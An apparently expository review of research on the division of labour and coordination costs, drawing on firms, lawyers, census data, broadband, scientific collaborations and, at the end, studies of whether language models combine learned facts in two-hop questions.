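In *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2004), Carlile illustrates the differences with the word "price", and his main case is the market for jet engines. The following example combines the two, using invented figures. Suppose a company sells engines to airlines at a profit. A designer reports that a better fuel pump will add $100,000 to the cost of each engine, and the sales office raises the price to match. Because both know exactly what the figure covers, the boundary between them is syntactic, and the designer only has to transfer the number.

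Now the company decides to sell its engines at cost and profit from servicing them for 25 years. When the designer calls an engine cheap, he still means that it costs little to build, while the maintenance staff mean that it costs little to keep running. The sales office still receives the correct figure of $100,000, but that figure leaves out how often the new pump will need repair. The company now has a semantic boundary. People can no longer rely on the old figure, so they have to find out what the others now mean by a cheap engine and translate between the cost of building it and the cost of owning it.

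Suppose they do this well, and discover that making worn parts easier to reach would add $500,000 to the cost of building an engine but save $100,000 a year in servicing. Over 25 years that saves $2.5 million, ignoring interest. Everyone understands the calculation, but the design department may have to find the $500,000 in its own budget. Its engineers may also have built their careers on light, powerful engines that are hard to take apart. At this pragmatic boundary they have to transform what they know, learning a new way to design and giving up some of the methods that made them successful. The company may also need to change its budgets and promotions so that designers benefit when repairs get cheaper.

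Crossing a harder boundary also requires everything the easier ones require. The designers can't negotiate over repairs without a common vocabulary and some idea of what the maintenance staff mean by it. Carlile thinks companies get into trouble when they treat a pragmatic boundary as a syntactic one. They keep exchanging the same figures in the same format because this worked until circumstances changed.

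One example is General Electric, which moved to a service-based business in the early 1990s. Airlines were keeping their aircraft for 25 or even 30 years instead of the 15 they had once expected, so maintenance had become a large source of income. The company's financial services business supplied the idea of selling the product cheaply and earning money from the customer over many years. To make this work for engines, General Electric let maintenance staff deal directly with designers and, in some cases, press them for changes. It also had to change who belonged to the design teams and who had the power to question a design.

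According to Carlile, General Electric rose from a distant third in the market to first within about a decade. Its rival Pratt & Whitney saw the value of servicing and bought some service companies, but did not redesign its engines or its organization for it. Pratt & Whitney soon found that it could make money only by servicing General Electric's engines, and usually lost money servicing its own. This supports Carlile's explanation because it suggests that owning a repair business was not enough. But he was writing after General Electric had won, and he doesn't separate the effect of easier servicing from other advantages General Electric may have had.

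The pragmatic boundary resembles the conflicts of interest that economists study, such as hold-up. A contract that paid designers for savings in maintenance could solve part of the problem, but they would still need time to learn how to design an engine that is easy to repair.

### How much specialists have to learn from each other

Bechky (2003), in *Sharing Meaning Across Occupational Communities*, found similar problems among engineers, technicians and assemblers making the same product on a production floor. She traced their misunderstandings to differences in the language they used, where and how they worked, and how they thought of the product. An engineer who works mainly with drawings may think of a machine as a set of dimensions, while an assembler thinks of it as parts that she has to fit together by hand. If she complains about a bracket, the engineer might help her more by coming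 to the machine and trying to tighten the bolt himself than by pointing to the drawing. Bechky found that people overcame such problems by creating common ground, which changed how they understood both the product and the way they made it.

Her findings, like Carlile's, suggest that specialists sometimes have to learn a good deal about one another's work. *How much do specialists have to learn from each other* (Schmickl and Kieser, 2008) calls this the cross-learning approach and describes it as the dominant view of how specialists develop new products together. It could take a great deal of time as the number of specialties grows. If four specialists each spend 50 hours on each of the other three fields, they spend 600 hours in all, or 150 each. Ten specialists would spend 4,500 hours, or 450 each. The time per person rises almost in proportion to the number of fields, much as it does in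 Brooks's count of pairs.

Schmickl and Kieser side with a rival view, that a suitable way of organizing the work can replace most of this learning. They emphasize three arrangements:

- Transactive memory is a group's knowledge of who knows what, so that people can consult an expert instead of learning the subject.
- Modularization divides the product into parts joined by interfaces, so that each specialist can ignore how the other parts work.
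- With prototyping, people build an early version and see whether the parts work together, which can reveal a mistake that nobody knew enough to predict.

If each specialist needed only 50 hours to learn how the work was organized, whether the team had four specialties or ten, this coordination cost per person would not rise with the size of the team. In the Becker–Murphy model, it would then not limit specialization. The hours needed probably do rise somewhat with the number of specialties, since a prototype that combines ten is harder to understand than one that combines four.

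Earlier research supported Schmickl and Kieser's view for incremental innovations, which improve an existing product. Radical innovations are a harder case because people may not yet know how to divide the product into parts. Schmickl and Kieser examined this case by comparing incremental and radical projects in one electrotechnical company.

*Knowledge Partitioning in the Interfirm Division of Labor* examines how carmakers and their suppliers divide knowledge. In ordinary projects, knowing how to fit a vehicle's components together mattered more for a carmaker than understanding each component in detail, because the supplier could provide the detailed knowledge. When the technology was new to the supplier, the carmaker needed to know more about the component itself so that the two firms could solve unfamiliar problems together. Zahra and colleagues also distinguish "architectural" knowledge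 of how parts fit together from knowledge of the parts. The carmaker study suggests that a clean division of knowledge works well for familiar technology, while new technology requires some overlap. This agrees with Carlile, who holds that old ways of sharing knowledge become inadequate when something new comes up.

However, new problems do not always seem to require long explanations. Majchrzak, More and Faraj (2012), in *Transcending Knowledge Differences in Cross-Functional Teams*, followed three very different teams over time as they worked on such problems. The teams reached solutions without following the usual advice to identify the differences between members' knowledge, explain them at length and confront them openly. They quickly made rough versions of a possible answer together, which the researchers call scaffolds, and kept changing them. Members took responsibility for turning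 what they knew into something the others could use, and avoided personal conflict.

The four specialists with the faulty blood sugar meter could work this way. They might sketch each step from the drop of blood to the number on the screen, and each mark where an error could enter. The doctor adds to the sketch a drug that some of the patients take, the chemist says it might react with the strip, and the programmer suggests having the meter display a question about it. The doctor can contribute without learning electrochemistry because he only has to say what he knows at a point where someone else can use it.

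This evidence is encouraging but limited. In *Knowledge Management in Organizations*, Hislop, Bosua and Helms (2018) rightly ask readers how typical the three teams are. The study was exploratory and did not compare these teams with similar ones that discussed their differences in depth, so in-depth discussion, though slower, might have produced better solutions. The study also does not contradict the carmaker study, because an engineer who already understands a supplier's component may be able to improve a rough sketch at once, without anyone stopping to explain it.

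## Tests of whether market size or coordination costs limit specialization

Engineers, assemblers and carmakers have to spend effort understanding one another, but it may be a lack of work for narrower specialists, as Smith thought, that keeps them from specializing further.

The example of American lawyers shows how hard it is to separate the effects of market size and coordination costs. According to census figures in Garicano and Hubbard's *Specialization, Firms, and Markets* (2009), the number of lawyers rose from about 296,000 in 1982 to 435,000 in 1992, while the share who did not work mainly in one field fell from 44 to 29 percent. Smith might say this happened because people and companies needed more legal work, which gave specialists enough clients, while Becker and Murphy might say there was more law to know or lawyers had found it easier to work together.

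### The identification problem

Two possible causes changed together, so the data can't show which one mattered. Economists call this an identification problem, and it also affects the dispute over why physicians specialize more in big cities. Duranton and Jayet (2011), in *Is the Division of Labour Limited by the Extent of the Market?*, cite James Baumgardner's 1988 study of American physicians as evidence that specialization increases with the size of the market, while Becker and Murphy credited lower coordination costs.

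In the numerical example of the Becker–Murphy model, new arrivals made jobs narrower only in the town of forty, and easier communication did so only in the market of a thousand. An economist could therefore look for places where the number of customers grew while communication stayed the same, or where communication improved while the number of customers stayed the same. A third possible test, based on Becker and Murphy's argument about pediatricians, is to look for several people with the same specialty in one market.

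All three tests are hard to carry out because market size and coordination costs can change together and specialization is hard to measure. A town that doubles in size may also get better roads and telephone lines, and a fast internet connection can help a firm find customers as well as talk to its own staff. Occupational categories can also be too broad to show people's specialties. Garicano and Hubbard point out that some corporate lawyers concentrate on securities, but the census counts them simply as corporate lawyers.

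Specialization is also difficult to measure. Duranton and Jayet explain that there is no standard list of tasks for the whole economy, because the procedures a physician performs have nothing in common with a lawyer's work. Most researchers therefore count occupations or job titles and assume that more distinct titles mean narrower jobs.

### More clients in small towns

Garicano and Hubbard came closest to isolating the effect of market size. In 1992 the Census Bureau asked law offices how many of their lawyers worked mainly in each of 13 fields, such as tax, insurance or criminal law, and how many were general practitioners. Garicano and Hubbard used these answers to compare offices across counties, measuring each county's market by the number of people employed there.

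The main comparison leaves out large cities and suburbs. Lubbock, Texas, has about twice as many jobs as Abilene and probably needs about twice as much of the same legal work. Houston has eighteen times as many jobs as Lubbock, but some of its companies may have moved there for services that smaller cities don't offer. The comparison therefore covers about 6,000 law offices in small, fairly isolated counties, the largest of which contains Tucson, Arizona. It also adjusts for the mix of local industries and the size of local employers. After these adjustments, lawyers in larger counties earned about the same share of their revenue from individuals, rather than businesses or governments, as lawyers in smaller ones. This suggests that the larger markets needed more of the same kind of legal work.

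The share of lawyers who specialized was about 9.5 percentage points higher in a county with twice as many jobs as another. It was about 27 points higher in a county with 90,000 jobs than in one with 12,000. The larger counties did not have more lawyers per person, so their specialists probably did not depend on clients from elsewhere.

Garicano and Hubbard did not measure how easily the lawyers could communicate. But two lawyers in the same small town can talk to each other about as easily in a county with 12,000 jobs as in one with 90,000, while a lawyer who took only insurance cases in the smaller county might soon run out of cases. The number of clients probably explains most of the difference in specialization, as Smith would expect.

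Lawyers may also need less coordination than most specialists. In an earlier draft, Garicano and Hubbard (2003) used a survey of Chicago lawyers and found that a substantial share of partners rarely or never worked with other partners in their firm. A divorce lawyer and a tax lawyer who handle separate cases have little to coordinate. If coordination costs are low, the Becker–Murphy model also implies that market size is more likely to limit specialization.

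The pattern was weaker across the whole country, including large cities and suburbs, where doubling a county's employment went with a rise of about 5.8 points. The estimates for large markets alone were similar. If Becker and Murphy are right that market size matters little in big cities, an increase in employment there should have had hardly any effect. But the clients of big-city lawyers differ from those of small-town lawyers even after the adjustments, so some of the additional specialists may be there because companies in big cities need different legal work.

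### Rare occupations and new job titles

Duranton and Jayet looked at almost the whole range of occupations instead of one profession. In their model, a specialist must do only one task, full time. Suppose the trucking firms in a small town need 10 hours of repairs a week. A mechanic would be idle most of the time, so the drivers do the repairs themselves. In a city where trucking firms need 400 hours a week, ten mechanics can each work 40 hours. Rare specialists should therefore make up a larger share of the workforce in large cities.

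One study tested whether market size limits specialization, using more than five million records from the 1990 French census that covered 454 occupations in 360 urban areas. Within each industry, it ranked occupations by number of workers and divided the ranking into four groups. The share of workers in the rarest group was on average 70 percent larger in Paris than in the smallest cities, so if these occupations employed 5 percent of workers in a small city, they would employ 8.5 percent in Paris. The comparison adjusts for some industries being more common in large cities.

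This is strong evidence that specialization increases with city size, but it fits both explanations. The ten mechanics might all do the same repairs, or some might specialize in brakes and others in engines, but the census could count them all as mechanics. Duranton and Jayet acknowledge that they may miss such specialization within occupations. They also note that market size may not be the only influence on specialization, and cite Becker and Murphy.

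American censuses from 1860 to 1940 have finer detail, because people described their jobs in their own words. Carollo, Cohen and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Adam Smith and the Division of Labor*, reduced millions of these descriptions to about 10,000 standard titles. The number of titles in use rose from about 800 in 1860 to more than 6,000 in 1940. Vague titles such as "laborer" and "clerk" became less common from about 1880. A government dictionary of occupations offers some support for using job titles to measure specialization. In industries with more titles, its job descriptions tended to be shorter, as one would expect if each job involved fewer tasks.

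Population was the strongest predictor of the number of job titles among the county characteristics that Carollo and colleagues examined. A county whose population was one standard deviation larger had about 80 percent more titles. Some of this difference may arise because larger counties are more likely to include rare jobs by chance. If one worker in 10,000 is a piano tuner everywhere, a county with 1,000 workers has about a 10 percent chance of having one, while a county with 50,000 workers almost certainly does. The larger county will therefore list more titles even if its people are no more specialized.

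Their trade result is more useful for separating market size from coordination costs. Counties with better access to trade with the rest of the country also had more job titles, about 14 percent more for each standard deviation of access. Better access gives a specialist more customers in distant places without adding people nearby, so this result supports Smith. But that interpretation depends on treating lower trade costs as a larger market, as Limão and Xu (2021) do in *Size, Trade, Technology and the Division of Labor*, using a model fitted to American manufacturing from 1987 to 2007. Becker and Murphy could count some of the same savings as lower coordination costs.

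Carollo and colleagues also found that specialization increased with invention. An industry with 1 percent more patents over the previous decade had about 0.35 percent more job titles. They based this estimate on breakthrough inventions to reduce the chance that specialization caused the patents. Becker and Murphy's model predicts such an effect because general knowledge raises the return on learning a narrow task, but Smith also connected machinery with the division of labor. The result therefore shows that market size is not the only influence on specialization, though it does not show that coordination costs are the main limit.

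In *Division of Labor and Productivity Advantage of Cities*, Tian (2021) counted the non-managerial occupations in each Brazilian manufacturing plant. Employers chose the occupations from a list of more than 2,500 with detailed descriptions. To justify this count as a measure of specialization, Tian cites German survey data in which workers in plants with more occupations performed fewer kinds of task.

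Among plants of similar size in the same industry, doubling the city's population density was associated with about 1.8 percent more occupations. A plant in São Paulo had about 19 percent more occupations than a similar plant in Itaperuna, a medium-sized city. Many factories sell to customers far away, so this pattern does not necessarily support Smith's view that market size limits specialization. In an earlier version of the paper, Tian (2019) looked separately at industries that export much of what they make. If local demand were the limit, city size should have mattered less for their plants, which depend less on local customers, but the effect was almost exactly the same as for all the plants.

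This result counts against a simple version of Smith's explanation, in which local demand limits how far a factory can divide its work. Lower coordination costs are one possible alternative explanation. Another is that a large city has more specialists to hire, so a factory that needs a rare kind of machinist can find one. Firms with complicated products, which would have specialized workers anywhere, may also choose to locate in large cities.

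Tian built a model to separate the effect of firms' choice of location from the effect of the city itself. In the model, the division of labor accounts for 17 percent of the productivity advantage of larger Brazilian cities. About half of that comes from firms' choice of location and half from the city's effect on any given firm. But Tian assumes that larger cities make the division of labor less costly, so this calculation can't show whether coordination costs are the limit on specialization.

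### Many small buyers or a few large ones

Market size can mean the total amount people buy or the number of separate buyers. Suppose an industry builds ten chemical plants a year. If ten companies build one each, none has enough work for its own plant designers, and an outside engineering firm can serve them all. If two companies build five each, both may keep their own designers, leaving little work for an outside firm even though total demand is the same.

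Arora, Vogt and Yoon (2009), in *Is the division of labor limited by the extent of the market?*, tested whether market size limits specialization in the chemical industry by comparing countries and technologies. The number of specialized engineering firms, which design plants for other companies, increased with the number of potential buyers but not with their average size. When large companies accounted for more of the investment, small companies invested less. Fewer engineering firms then survived, which further discouraged small companies from investing.

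These results support Smith if the extent of the market means the number of buyers. They may also reflect coordination costs. If hiring an outside firm required only paying its fee, even a large company would have reason to use one that had designed more plants than its own staff had. Large companies may design plants themselves partly to avoid the trouble of explaining their needs and agreeing on terms.

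Carollo and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern in American manufacturing. Industries had more job titles where the average firm was larger, although doubling firm size was associated with only about 3 percent more titles. For a given level of industry employment in a city, there were fewer titles when that employment was spread across more establishments. The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues counted specialized firms, while Carollo and colleagues counted specialized jobs. A large chemical company that designs its own plants may employ highly specialized engineers but give no work to outside engineering firms.

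If people could work together as easily across firms as within them, the number of firms a given workforce was divided among should have little effect on specialization. It did have an effect, which suggests that coordination was harder between firms than within them. But large firms may have had more job titles because they made more complicated products, and administrative jobs also contributed to the growth in titles. Some of the new jobs may have existed because large firms were difficult to coordinate, so the number of titles is an unreliable measure of how well these firms coordinated their work.

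Law firms provide clearer evidence that coordination costs matter, although these costs affected which firms specialists worked in more than how narrow their fields were. In the small counties that Garicano and Hubbard studied, about half the increase in specialization took place between firms, meaning the additional specialists worked only with others in their own field. As markets grew, fields such as insurance law tended to split off into separate firms, while corporate law, tax and other fields in which lawyers mainly draw up agreements tended to stay together in the same firms.

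The reason may be that clients in these fields often don't know which specialist they need. A company planning to buy a factory may not realize that the purchase raises tax and environmental questions. Its corporate lawyer may notice them but keep the work, because sending it to another firm means losing the fee. Partners in the same firm share revenue, so they have less reason to keep work that a colleague could do better. A company facing a lawsuit over an accident, by contrast, usually knows what kind of lawyer to look for.

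The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Corporate lawyers tended to work in firms with a high share of tax, banking and environmental lawyers. Risk sharing would not explain this, because corporate, banking and real estate lawyers often worked in the same firms even though demand for them rose and fell together. However, Garicano and Hubbard had no direct data on referrals, and they say more evidence is needed to distinguish between the possible explanations, preferably on how lawyers refer work and monitor one another.

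### Cheaper communication

Testing Becker and Murphy's explanation requires evidence from places where coordination became easier for reasons other than population growth. Tian found such a case in Brazil, where the government launched a plan in 2010 to bring broadband internet to poorly served areas. Between 2012 and 2014, it added 48,000 kilometers of main cable. The cables followed existing infrastructure inland from the coast, where undersea cables come ashore, so when a town got broadband depended mostly on its location and probably not on how its factories were doing.

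Tian followed about 92,000 manufacturing plants from 2006 to 2014 and treated a plant as connected once a new cable came within 250 kilometers. Connected plants increased their number of occupations by 1.36 percent relative to other plants. The two groups had followed similar trends before the cables arrived. A typical plant had about five occupations, so the increase is roughly one more occupation for every fourteen plants. Many plants within range may not have used the new service, in which case the effect was larger for those that did.

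Tian also used an index of how evenly a plant's workers were spread over its occupations, which is roughly the chance that two workers picked at random have different occupations. The index averaged 0.57 and rose by 0.066 in Tian's results table, but by 0.09 in the text. Either figure is a much larger change than the one in the number of occupations, and Tian does not explain the difference.

Tian removed computer technicians from the count in case the new occupations were just people hired to run the new equipment, and the increase was still 1.33 percent. In case plants had opened new departments, Tian removed occupations from any broad category that a plant had not employed before, which reduced the estimate to 0.96 percent.

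Brazilian firms told Tian that faster internet mainly made it easier to share work and monitor employees. Easier sharing improves communication and closer monitoring reduces shirking, and Becker and Murphy count both communication problems and shirking as coordination costs. Managers also became a smaller share of the staff. Tian interprets this as evidence that plants needed less coordination, but the evidence is weak because easier communication can lead to either more or fewer managers in Garicano's model.

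The effect of broadband was about 0.6 percentage points larger in a city twice the size. The Becker–Murphy model would predict this pattern if coordination costs were more often the limit on specialization in large cities. However, plants in large cities may also have been quicker to use the new connections, which could explain the same pattern.

The test does not completely separate the two explanations, because broadband may also have brought the plants more customers. Tian's main estimates do not hold the number of workers constant, so a plant that sold more and hired more people could have added occupations for that reason. The results were similar without the industries that export most, but sales within Brazil might also have grown. Comparing plants whose sales stayed about the same would help separate the explanations.

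Tian also cites a Dutch study by Borghans and Weel (2006), in which firms that adopted computers communicated better internally and had more specialized workers. This agrees with the Brazilian result, but the firms chose whether to adopt computers, so some may have bought them because they already planned to divide their work more finely.

Dessein and Santos showed that cheaper communication can also make jobs broader, but the tendency toward narrower jobs seems to have been stronger in these Brazilian and Dutch firms.

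### Where each limit applies

The following table compares what the studies varied and which explanation their results favor.

| Study | What varied | Main result | Limit it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgardner, American physicians | Size of local market | More specialization in larger markets | Either |
| Garicano and Hubbard, American lawyers | Jobs in small, isolated counties | 9.5 points more specialists when jobs double | Market size |
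| Duranton and Jayet, French cities | City population | 70 percent larger share of rare occupations in Paris than in the smallest cities | Either |
| Carollo and colleagues, American counties | Population and access to trade | 80 and 14 percent more job titles per standard deviation | Either, though the trade result leans toward market size |
| Arora and colleagues, chemical plants | Number and size of buyers | More engineering firms with more buyers, but not with larger ones | Market size, probably with coordination costs |
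| Tian, Brazilian exporting industries | City size | Same effect as in other industries | Not local market size |
| Tian, Brazilian broadband | Communication costs | 1.36 percent more occupations | Coordination costs |

Smith's claim that market size limits specialization has the best support in small towns, among people who serve local clients and can do most of their work alone. The lawyers and Smith's country carpenter both fit this description. Becker and Murphy accept that market size may matter most in such places, so the evidence on lawyers does not refute their argument. The evidence that coordination costs are the limit comes mainly from Brazilian factories, which can sell well beyond their own city and need many people to work on the same product.

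Garicano and Hubbard found a large effect, but they compared different places at one time, and the larger counties may have differed in ways they did not measure. Tian used a stronger design, following the same plants before and after broadband arrived, but found a small effect. A broadband connection was associated with about as many additional occupations as a 70 percent increase in the city's density. That is noticeable for one improvement in communication, but far too small to show that coordination costs are usually the main limit on specialization, as Becker and Murphy claimed.

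None of these studies tested Becker and Murphy's best argument, that cities contain many people with the same specialty. A test would require data on what each pediatrician or tax lawyer does, and on whether they divide their field further when referring patients or clients to one another becomes easier. A census that sorts specialized lawyers into only 13 fields lacks that detail.

The two limits can also apply to different people in the same city. A restaurant inspector may be unable to specialize further because the city has too few restaurants, while engineers at a factory that sells worldwide may keep their jobs broad because explaining a design to one another takes so long. Researchers are usually more like the engineers, since other researchers anywhere can use their published results.

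## Measured coordination costs in scientific collaboration

Researchers in different places can read one another's papers more easily than they can run a joint project. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler surveyed projects funded by the US National Science Foundation to find out how this difficulty affects them. NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science* summarizes their first study, from 2005, which covered 62 collaborations that the foundation supported under one program in 1998 and 1999. The projects varied in how many disciplines and universities their lead researchers came from.

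Projects that involved more universities reported fewer positive outcomes, and their members coordinated their work significantly less well. Having more disciplines was not associated with fewer reported positive outcomes.

This is surprising if differences in expertise are the main source of coordination costs. But combining knowledge across disciplines could still have costs that the totals hide. If a second discipline makes two more findings possible and misunderstandings prevent two others, the total in a survey will be the same. A moderate loss could also go undetected in a sample of only 62 projects.

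### Projects with several universities

The second study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), was much larger. It covered 491 projects, which Klemmer (2009), in *Collaboration on the Web*, identifies as Information Technology Research projects from 2001 to 2003. The lead researchers filled in questionnaires about who took part, how they coordinated, and what they achieved, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects with more universities again reported fewer outcomes. In Klemmer's summary, the loss seems clearest for new knowledge and training.

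Projects did better when researchers clearly divided responsibility for tasks and shared what they knew. Projects with more universities did less of this. Cummings and Kiesler used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between the number of universities and the number of outcomes was due to differences in coordination. They found that insufficient coordination explained why projects with more universities had fewer outcomes.

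In the Becker–Murphy model, a larger team spends more on coordination. These dispersed teams seem instead to have spent less on it and produced fewer results. This may have been carelessness or a sensible response to distance. If a meeting requires two days of travel instead of a walk down the corridor, people will hold fewer meetings, and forcing them to hold more would take time away from research.

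Some of the extra trouble comes from differences between universities rather than differences in expertise. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) notes that universities have different teaching calendars, use different technologies, interpret the rules on human subjects differently, and disagree about who owns intellectual property. Two psychologists with identical training could lose months because their universities' ethics boards disagree about a consent form.

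Cummings and Kiesler, in *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science*, suggest that specialized tasks and bureaucratic rules can make coordination harder in large scientific teams, because a discovery may require people to change their goals, tasks or collaborators midway. Dessein and Santos describe the same conflict between following a plan and adapting to events. A clear division of tasks probably helps most when researchers know roughly what they will have to do.

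The benefit of meeting in person is less clear. In the 2005 study, bringing distant researchers together slightly reduced the loss from spreading a project across several universities. *Collaboration structure, communication media, and problems in scientific work teams* surveyed experimental biologists, mathematicians, physicists and sociologists. They had more coordination problems when their teams were larger, farther apart or more dependent on one another's work. Those who used email reported fewer problems, but neither telephone calls nor face-to-face meetings made a significant difference. Teams may call more meetings when they are already in trouble, which would hide any benefit.

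Experience of working together seems to help more. Cummings and Kiesler looked at 3,911 pairs of collaborators in a third study, from 2008, which NESCent also summarizes. Pairs who had already done a project together worked together more closely, and distance and differences in discipline hurt them less. So differences in discipline mattered between individuals, even though projects with more disciplines had done as well as others in the 2005 study. Former partners may already have learned each other's vocabulary, which would be common knowledge in Grant's sense. But people who got on badly the first time are less likely to work together again, so experienced pairs may do better because they were compatible from the start.

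### Harder problems and larger teams

The same difficulty affects comparisons between projects. Researchers tend to bring in other universities and disciplines when they can't solve a problem alone, so large collaborations may have harder problems. Suppose a project at one university achieves 80 percent of what it planned, and a project at four universities achieves 60 percent only because its problem is harder. A survey would show that the four-university project achieved a quarter less, even though coordination didn't cause the difference.

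The mediation analysis doesn't remove this problem. A hard research question can make the work difficult to divide and also make success less likely, and it will then look as if poor coordination caused the failure. The lead researchers also reported on both coordination and results, so someone disappointed with her project may remember the coordination as worse than it was.

The survey covered only projects that had won funding, which could bias its estimate of coordination costs. Researchers who expected a collaboration to be too much trouble may never have applied. If reviewers were skeptical of proposals involving many universities, the ones they funded were probably better than average. Both effects would make the survey understate the costs. If reviewers instead favored such proposals and accepted weaker ones, the survey would overstate them.

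The finding that multidisciplinary projects reported as many positive outcomes as the others is a little easier to defend. If hard problems attract many disciplines, these projects should have looked worse than they really were. But they may also have attracted more capable researchers, which would have made them look better.

### An early computer network

One way to reduce selection bias is to follow the same universities before and after communication between them becomes easier. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, did this with Bitnet, an early academic network that carried email and data files. The City University of New York and Yale were the first to join, in May 1981. Of the institutions in their records, 66 were connected by 1984 and 225 by 1990.

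Agrawal and Goldfarb collected 16,495 papers published between 1981 and 1991 in seven leading electrical engineering journals. For every pair of 270 American universities, they recorded whether researchers from both had published a paper together in each year. Their difference-in-differences design compares the change in collaboration between universities that had both joined Bitnet with the change over the same years in pairs where at least one had not. The design compares each pair with its own past, so the result is not affected by lasting differences between pairs, such as any tendency for two large research universities to collaborate more than two small colleges.

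In a typical year, about 32 of every 10,000 pairs of universities connected to Bitnet published together, compared with about 7 of every 10,000 other pairs. The gap was roughly 24 before rounding. Agrawal and Goldfarb attribute only about 7 of the 24 to Bitnet, after allowing for lasting differences between pairs, general trends, and changes in the universities' engineering departments. Most of the gap had other causes. Universities that did a lot of research probably joined early, and collaboration may have been growing anyway.

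Agrawal and Goldfarb describe the effect as a 40 percent increase. They seem to have divided the effect by the average number of joint papers, 16.5 per 10,000 pairs. Dividing it by the average number of pairs with any joint paper, about 13 per 10,000, gives an increase of about 50 percent. The effect is large either way, though any particular pair of universities remained very unlikely to publish together in a given year.

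The timing supports their explanation. Collaboration did not rise significantly before both universities had joined. It began to rise the year after and rose substantially in the second and third years, as expected if researchers needed time to start and publish a project. Collaboration also did not rise when only one university in a pair had joined, which suggests that the network itself mattered and that the universities joining it were not just becoming more ambitious.

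Universities chose when to join Bitnet, and some may have joined because their researchers already wanted to work with people elsewhere. Agrawal and Goldfarb had no source of variation in joining dates that was unrelated to collaboration, so they say that Bitnet facilitated collaboration rather than caused it. Personal computers spread in the same years and may have helped too, but they would explain the result only if they reached each university at about the same time as Bitnet.

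The benefits were uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into three equal groups by their earlier research funding. Collaboration between top and middle universities rose by 133 percent, and the effect was several times greater if the two were close together, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. Collaboration between top universities did not increase significantly.

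Agrawal and Goldfarb think lower communication costs may have let researchers specialize in different parts of a project. For example, a laboratory with an expensive laser could run an experiment and send the measurements to someone across town to analyze. If so, this would fit Becker and Murphy's prediction that the division of labor becomes finer when coordination costs fall. But journal papers do not show who did which task, and Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge other possible explanations, such as easier monitoring of a partner's work.

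The computer network may have helped neighbors most because they can easily meet and so had more ideas to follow up by email. In a sample of 163 collaborations, a significant fraction involved people who already knew each other from working at the same institution, most often as professor and student. This agrees with the 2008 study of pairs, in which shared experience made distance less of an obstacle.

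Bitnet led to more collaboration, but it is uncertain whether it led to better research. Middle-ranked universities published more in the seven journals after joining, while other universities did not. The journals did not expand, so the study could detect a change in who published in them but not an overall increase in good research.

### Cheaper flights and arranged meetings

A study of travel costs gives better evidence on the quality of the work. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020) studied American chemists before and after a low-cost airline began flying between their cities. Collaborations increased by 30 to 110 percent, depending on the estimate. There were also more high-quality and novel projects, and more projects that combined knowledge from different subfields. The airline may prefer routes between cities that are already growing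 closer, but it is unlikely to choose them based on chemists' plans to collaborate, so this design is less open to selection bias than a comparison of funded projects.

Random assignment deals with selection more thoroughly. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau and colleagues (2017) studied biomedical researchers at Harvard Medical School who were interested in a new grant. They randomly assigned the researchers to 90-minute sessions where people described their work to one another. Because assignment was random, pairs in the same session had, on average, no harder problems or more compatible personalities than pairs in different sessions, so any difference beyond chance must have come from the sessions.

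Attending the same session raised a pair's chance of applying for the grant together from 0.16 to 0.28 percent, a 75 percent increase. That is only 12 more joint applications per 10,000 pairs, but the researchers had spent just an hour and a half together. They already belonged to the same medical school and could easily have looked each other up, so even a short search for a partner seems to deter people.

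The effect was larger for researchers with the same specialization. A chemist can more easily see what another chemist could contribute than what a statistician could, even though she may need the statistician more. This fits Grant's view that specialists need some common knowledge. The sessions led to more attempts at collaboration, but the experiment measured only whether people applied together, not whether the resulting research was better.

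The experiment gives the most reliable evidence of an obstacle to collaboration, but that obstacle was finding a partner. Cummings and Kiesler asked what happens after the partners start work, and neither the Bitnet study nor the study of flights measured how much a project loses with each additional university. A funding agency could test this more directly. Among the multi-university projects it had already decided to support, it could randomly choose half to receive a coordinator and a travel budget, and give the rest the same amount of money for research. Reviewers who did not know which projects had coordinators could then judge the results. If the coordinators helped six-university projects much more than two-university ones, this would be good evidence that the additional universities had made coordination harder.

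## Whether a language model can combine the facts it has learned

A chemist and a statistician have to meet because neither knows what the other knows. A language model may have learned both subjects from its training text, so no meeting is needed. How much coordination this avoids depends on how well the model can combine the facts it has learned.

Suppose the training text includes a paper showing that a certain drug releases a compound in the blood. Another paper, in a different journal, shows that this compound reacts with the enzyme in a blood sugar strip. Making full use of the two papers takes four separate abilities:

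- A model stores the facts if training leaves both of them in its weights.
- It recalls a fact if it can produce it when someone asks, for example, what the drug releases.
- It combines the facts if it can answer a question that requires both, such as whether anything the drug releases reacts with the strip.
- It notices the connection if it brings the facts together when nobody has pointed to them, perhaps while looking for the reason why a few patients get wrong readings.

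Storing knowledge is the hard part for a human team. Language models store a great deal of it, but they can recall two facts perfectly and still fail to combine them.

### Questions with a missing middle

Researchers test whether a model can combine facts by asking two-hop questions, which it can answer only by joining two separate facts. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that he was married to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge between the two facts, but the question doesn't name him. A model that reasons in writing can write his name first and then recall who his wife was. Answering "Yoko Ono" immediately, without writing anything first, is a harder test.

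A correct answer may not show that the model combined two facts. The song and Yoko Ono appear together on many web pages, so the model may have learned to associate them without using Lennon. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), memorized answers can explain much, but not all, of models' success on such questions.

One remedy is to discard every question whose subject and answer may have appeared together in the training text. When researchers did this, the best models combined the facts they knew in about 80 percent of cases when the facts were linked by a country, but in only about 5 percent when they were linked by a year. An example of a question linked by a year is which country hosted the Olympics in the year an actress was born.

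Balesni and colleagues used a stricter remedy and made up the facts. In their data, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They invented 693 such trios. For 450 of them, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question that combines them, answered once with written reasoning and once without, so that a model could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, the training data contained only the two separate facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. With 30 wordings of each item, the training data came to 68,580 question-answer pairs.

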